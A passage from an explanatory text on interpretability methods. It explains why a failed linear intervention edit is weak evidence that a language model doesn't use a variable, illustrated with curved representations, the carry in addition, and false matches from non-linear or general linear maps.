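The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a probe can decode the variable, and the researcher thinks the network is as likely to use it as not. If the network does not use the variable, the edit fails 95% of the time and succeeds through some unused route the other 5%. If the network does use it, the edit fails 10% of the time when the variable's representation is straight and 70% when it is curved. Both shapes are equally likely, whether or not the network uses the variable.

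| Shape of the variable | Chance of failure if used | Belief that it is used, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be straight | 10% | 10% |
| Unknown | 40% | 30% |
| Known to be curved | 70% | 42% |

If the shape is unknown, for example, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.30. A failed edit is therefore strong evidence that the model doesn't use the variable if the researcher has ruled out curvature, and weak evidence if the variable is known to be curved. The 70% figure is close to the failure rate of the first-coordinate swap in the seven-weekday reader, but nobody knows the corresponding rate for language models.

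A second failed edit adds less evidence than it seems to, because both edits may have failed for the same reason. If the representation's shape is unknown and the two outcomes are otherwise independent, belief falls from 30% to 22%. A researcher who ignored the shared cause would lower it to 15%. If curvature always causes both edits to fail or neither, belief falls only to 28%.

Plotting the average activation for each value of the variable is a better way to rule out curvature than training a linear probe, since linear probes also decode curved variables accurately.

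### Checks on a failed edit

The most direct test of the hidden premise is to give the later layers a state that a real input produces. The simplest version swaps the whole activation for one from another input, at the same layer and position. If this works where the linear edit failed, the site holds enough information to change the answer, and the problem is the subspace, the shape or the optimisation.

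If swapping the whole activation fails too, the model may still use the variable, because the swap copies everything else at that position. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In a successful swap, the model takes the answer's position from the source but outputs the letter at that position in the base question. In Gemma-2 2B, whole-activation swaps did this 44% of the time on average across layers, compared with 77% for DAS.

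One remedy is to choose pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest, but then everything the network has computed from that variable differs too. This happened when Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in two-digit addition, such as the 1 carried into the tens column in 27 + 64. When the pairs differed only in the carry, swaps at the last token of Llama 3.1 8B seemed to locate it in the middle layers, but with random pairs the swaps failed completely. Mueller and colleagues think the successful swaps had moved the tens digit of the answer, which in the matched pairs always changes with the carry.

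A more selective check swaps the full subspace that contains the curve. The researcher averages the activations for each value, finds the few directions that account for the variation among those averages, and swaps them all together. For an ideal weekday circle, this means swapping two dimensions instead of one. If the larger swap works, the smaller one probably failed because it covered only part of the curve. But the larger subspace may also contain another variable. To test for that, the researcher can swap in activations from source inputs that share the base input's value but differ in other ways. The answer should stay the same. If the larger swap fails, there may still be a copy of the variable elsewhere, or the later layers may depend on directions in which the averages vary little.

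The third check inserts a natural state that has the intended value and otherwise resembles the base, such as the activation from the same sentence with Thursday in place of Monday. If this insertion works but a linear edit towards Thursday fails at the same site, the linear edit very likely failed because of where it moved the activation. The check does not show which part of the activation encodes the day of the week. A natural vector can also be inconsistent with the unedited positions around it, and in the number-comparison task inserting one usually failed for reasons that remain unclear. The check can't be run if no input combines the new value with the rest of the base.

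In a related approach cited by Liu and Chen, Luo and colleagues train a diffusion model on activations and use it to move steered activations back towards natural ones. This can supply a state when no matching input is available, but the correction might also undo part of the intended change.

### The carry in written-out addition

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows how hard a failed edit can be to interpret. The paper examines arithmetic in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published checkpoints from successive stages of training. The first checkpoint was trained on example answers, and the final one also went through preference training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model could write out its working before answering.

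Dalton tried to change the carry into one column with Boundless DAS, using pairs of four-digit sums chosen so that a successful swap would change only one digit of the answer. Dalton searched four layers and two positions, using 1,024 pairs for training and another 256 to choose among the candidates. For both checkpoints, the chosen edit was at layer 7, just before the model computed the target column.

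On 64 held-out pairs, the swap gave the predicted answer once (1.6%) for the first checkpoint and eight times (12.5%) for the final one. Dalton concludes that these methods do not reliably control the carry, but does not conclude that the carry is absent or irrelevant. Dalton lists distributed computation and a non-linear representation as possible explanations, but adds that the results cannot distinguish these from a poor choice of location, failed optimisation or a wrong assumption about the carry itself.

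Curvature is not the obvious explanation for this failure, because the carry is either 0 or 1 and two points always lie on a straight line. Curvature could still matter indirectly, for example if the direction from "no carry" to "carry" changed with the digits in the column. The swapped subspace covered about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, so it was not too small, as a single axis is for a circle. Its size may have caused a different problem, because swapping half an activation copies many unrelated features. In the first checkpoint, the swap preserved the other digits of the answer in only 62.5% of pairs.

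Dalton also swapped the whole layer-27 activations at the eight tokens before the target column. None of the 64 pairs gave the complete predicted answer. Each swapped vector came from a real run, so an unnatural vector at any one of these positions cannot explain the failure. The choice of layer and number of tokens was based on only 16 problems, so a better site may exist.

The probes also could not read the carry clearly. At the end of the prompt, they identified the incoming carry 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, their accuracy was only 57–61%. That point may not be near the relevant column, so the carry could be easier to read when the model needs it.

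A redundant copy is a particularly plausible explanation because the model writes out its working. If the text already states the carry, attention layers can retrieve it from there after the edit. Another of Dalton's experiments fits this account. Blocking attention to the passage that applies a carry disrupted the answer about as much as blocking a random passage. Also blocking the preceding passage, where the model computes the carry, disrupted the final checkpoint more than blocking two random passages. But this also changed other digits, so the model may have lost more than the carry.

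The most useful next check would be to swap whole activations at every token from where the working first determines the carry up to the target column. If the answer then changed as predicted, the model would be using the carry or something computed from it, and the original edits would have missed a copy. Running DAS over the same tokens would then show whether a linear subspace is enough. If even the full swap failed, the model might not use a separate carry. It could, for instance, estimate the total of several columns together.

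### Why dropping linearity is no simple cure

When a linear swap fails, a researcher can try a non-linear one. The researcher passes the activation through an invertible non-linear network, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and converts the result back. For the weekday circle, the network could turn the angle into a single coordinate, so that every swap stayed on the circle.

The trouble is that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any hypothesis succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

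1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

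Because each activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can in effect recover the base and source that a swap combined. It can then compute the algorithm's answer and output an activation that makes the network produce that answer, so the computation that the researcher attributes to the network happens in the map.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. But in the same paper, non-linear maps trained on language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% in the task of choosing which of two people received something. Those models could not do the task, so the fifth assumption was not necessary in practice. IIA was low on names that were not in the training data, so testing on new material can expose some false matches.

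Linear maps can miss variables that the network uses. More flexible maps can capture some of these, but they can also find variables that the network does not use, and there is no agreed rule for how much flexibility to allow. In a 2025 competition, one team tried a non-linear version of DAS on the carry in two-digit addition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) cautions that such a method needs further validation to confirm that the model uses what the method finds.

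A linear test is useful because it is hard to pass. With the illustrative numbers above and an unknown shape, a linear edit succeeds 60% of the time if the network uses the variable and 5% if it does not, so a success raises belief that the network uses the variable from 50% to 92%. If a flexible map succeeded 95% of the time when the network uses the variable and 80% when it does not, its success would raise that belief only to 54%. An unrestricted map that always succeeds would leave it at 50%.

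A slightly more flexible linear map can make a swap succeed without showing that the model uses the variable. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. They added an arbitrary invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and the swap worked. But when they deleted those two dimensions from the model's activations, it still solved 98.8% of the sums, compared with 99.1% before. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion, but the result suggests that the model does not need this supposed carry variable.

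The reason is that a rotation reads and writes along the same direction, whereas a general linear map can use two. If Δ is the difference between source and base, swapping one coordinate gives

h' = h_base + w(r·Δ), with r·w = 1

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. For a rotation, r and w are the same. Suppose the carry separates activations along the first axis, and moving along the second axis changes the answer by ten, but the model never connects the two. With Δ = (1, 0), a map with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, k) moves the activation k units along the second axis, and k can be as large as the researcher likes. A rotation can move it at most half a unit.

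Sutter and colleagues could also make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do. A researcher can use such a hypothesis as a control. If the map fits it as well as it fits the real hypothesis, the fit is little evidence for the real one. Sutter and colleagues also prove that plain rotations can produce the same kind of false match under stricter conditions, so using only rotations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

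Linear swaps can still be used for many curved variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that, as of August 2025, there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable in a truly non-linear form, although some features needed several linear dimensions. The weekday circle, the character count and the number helix each fit entirely or almost entirely in a flat subspace of nine or fewer dimensions. Swapping that whole subspace is still linear, so it can accommodate the curve while remaining a fairly demanding test. It would not help with the onion code in the small GRUs, where different positions share the same directions.
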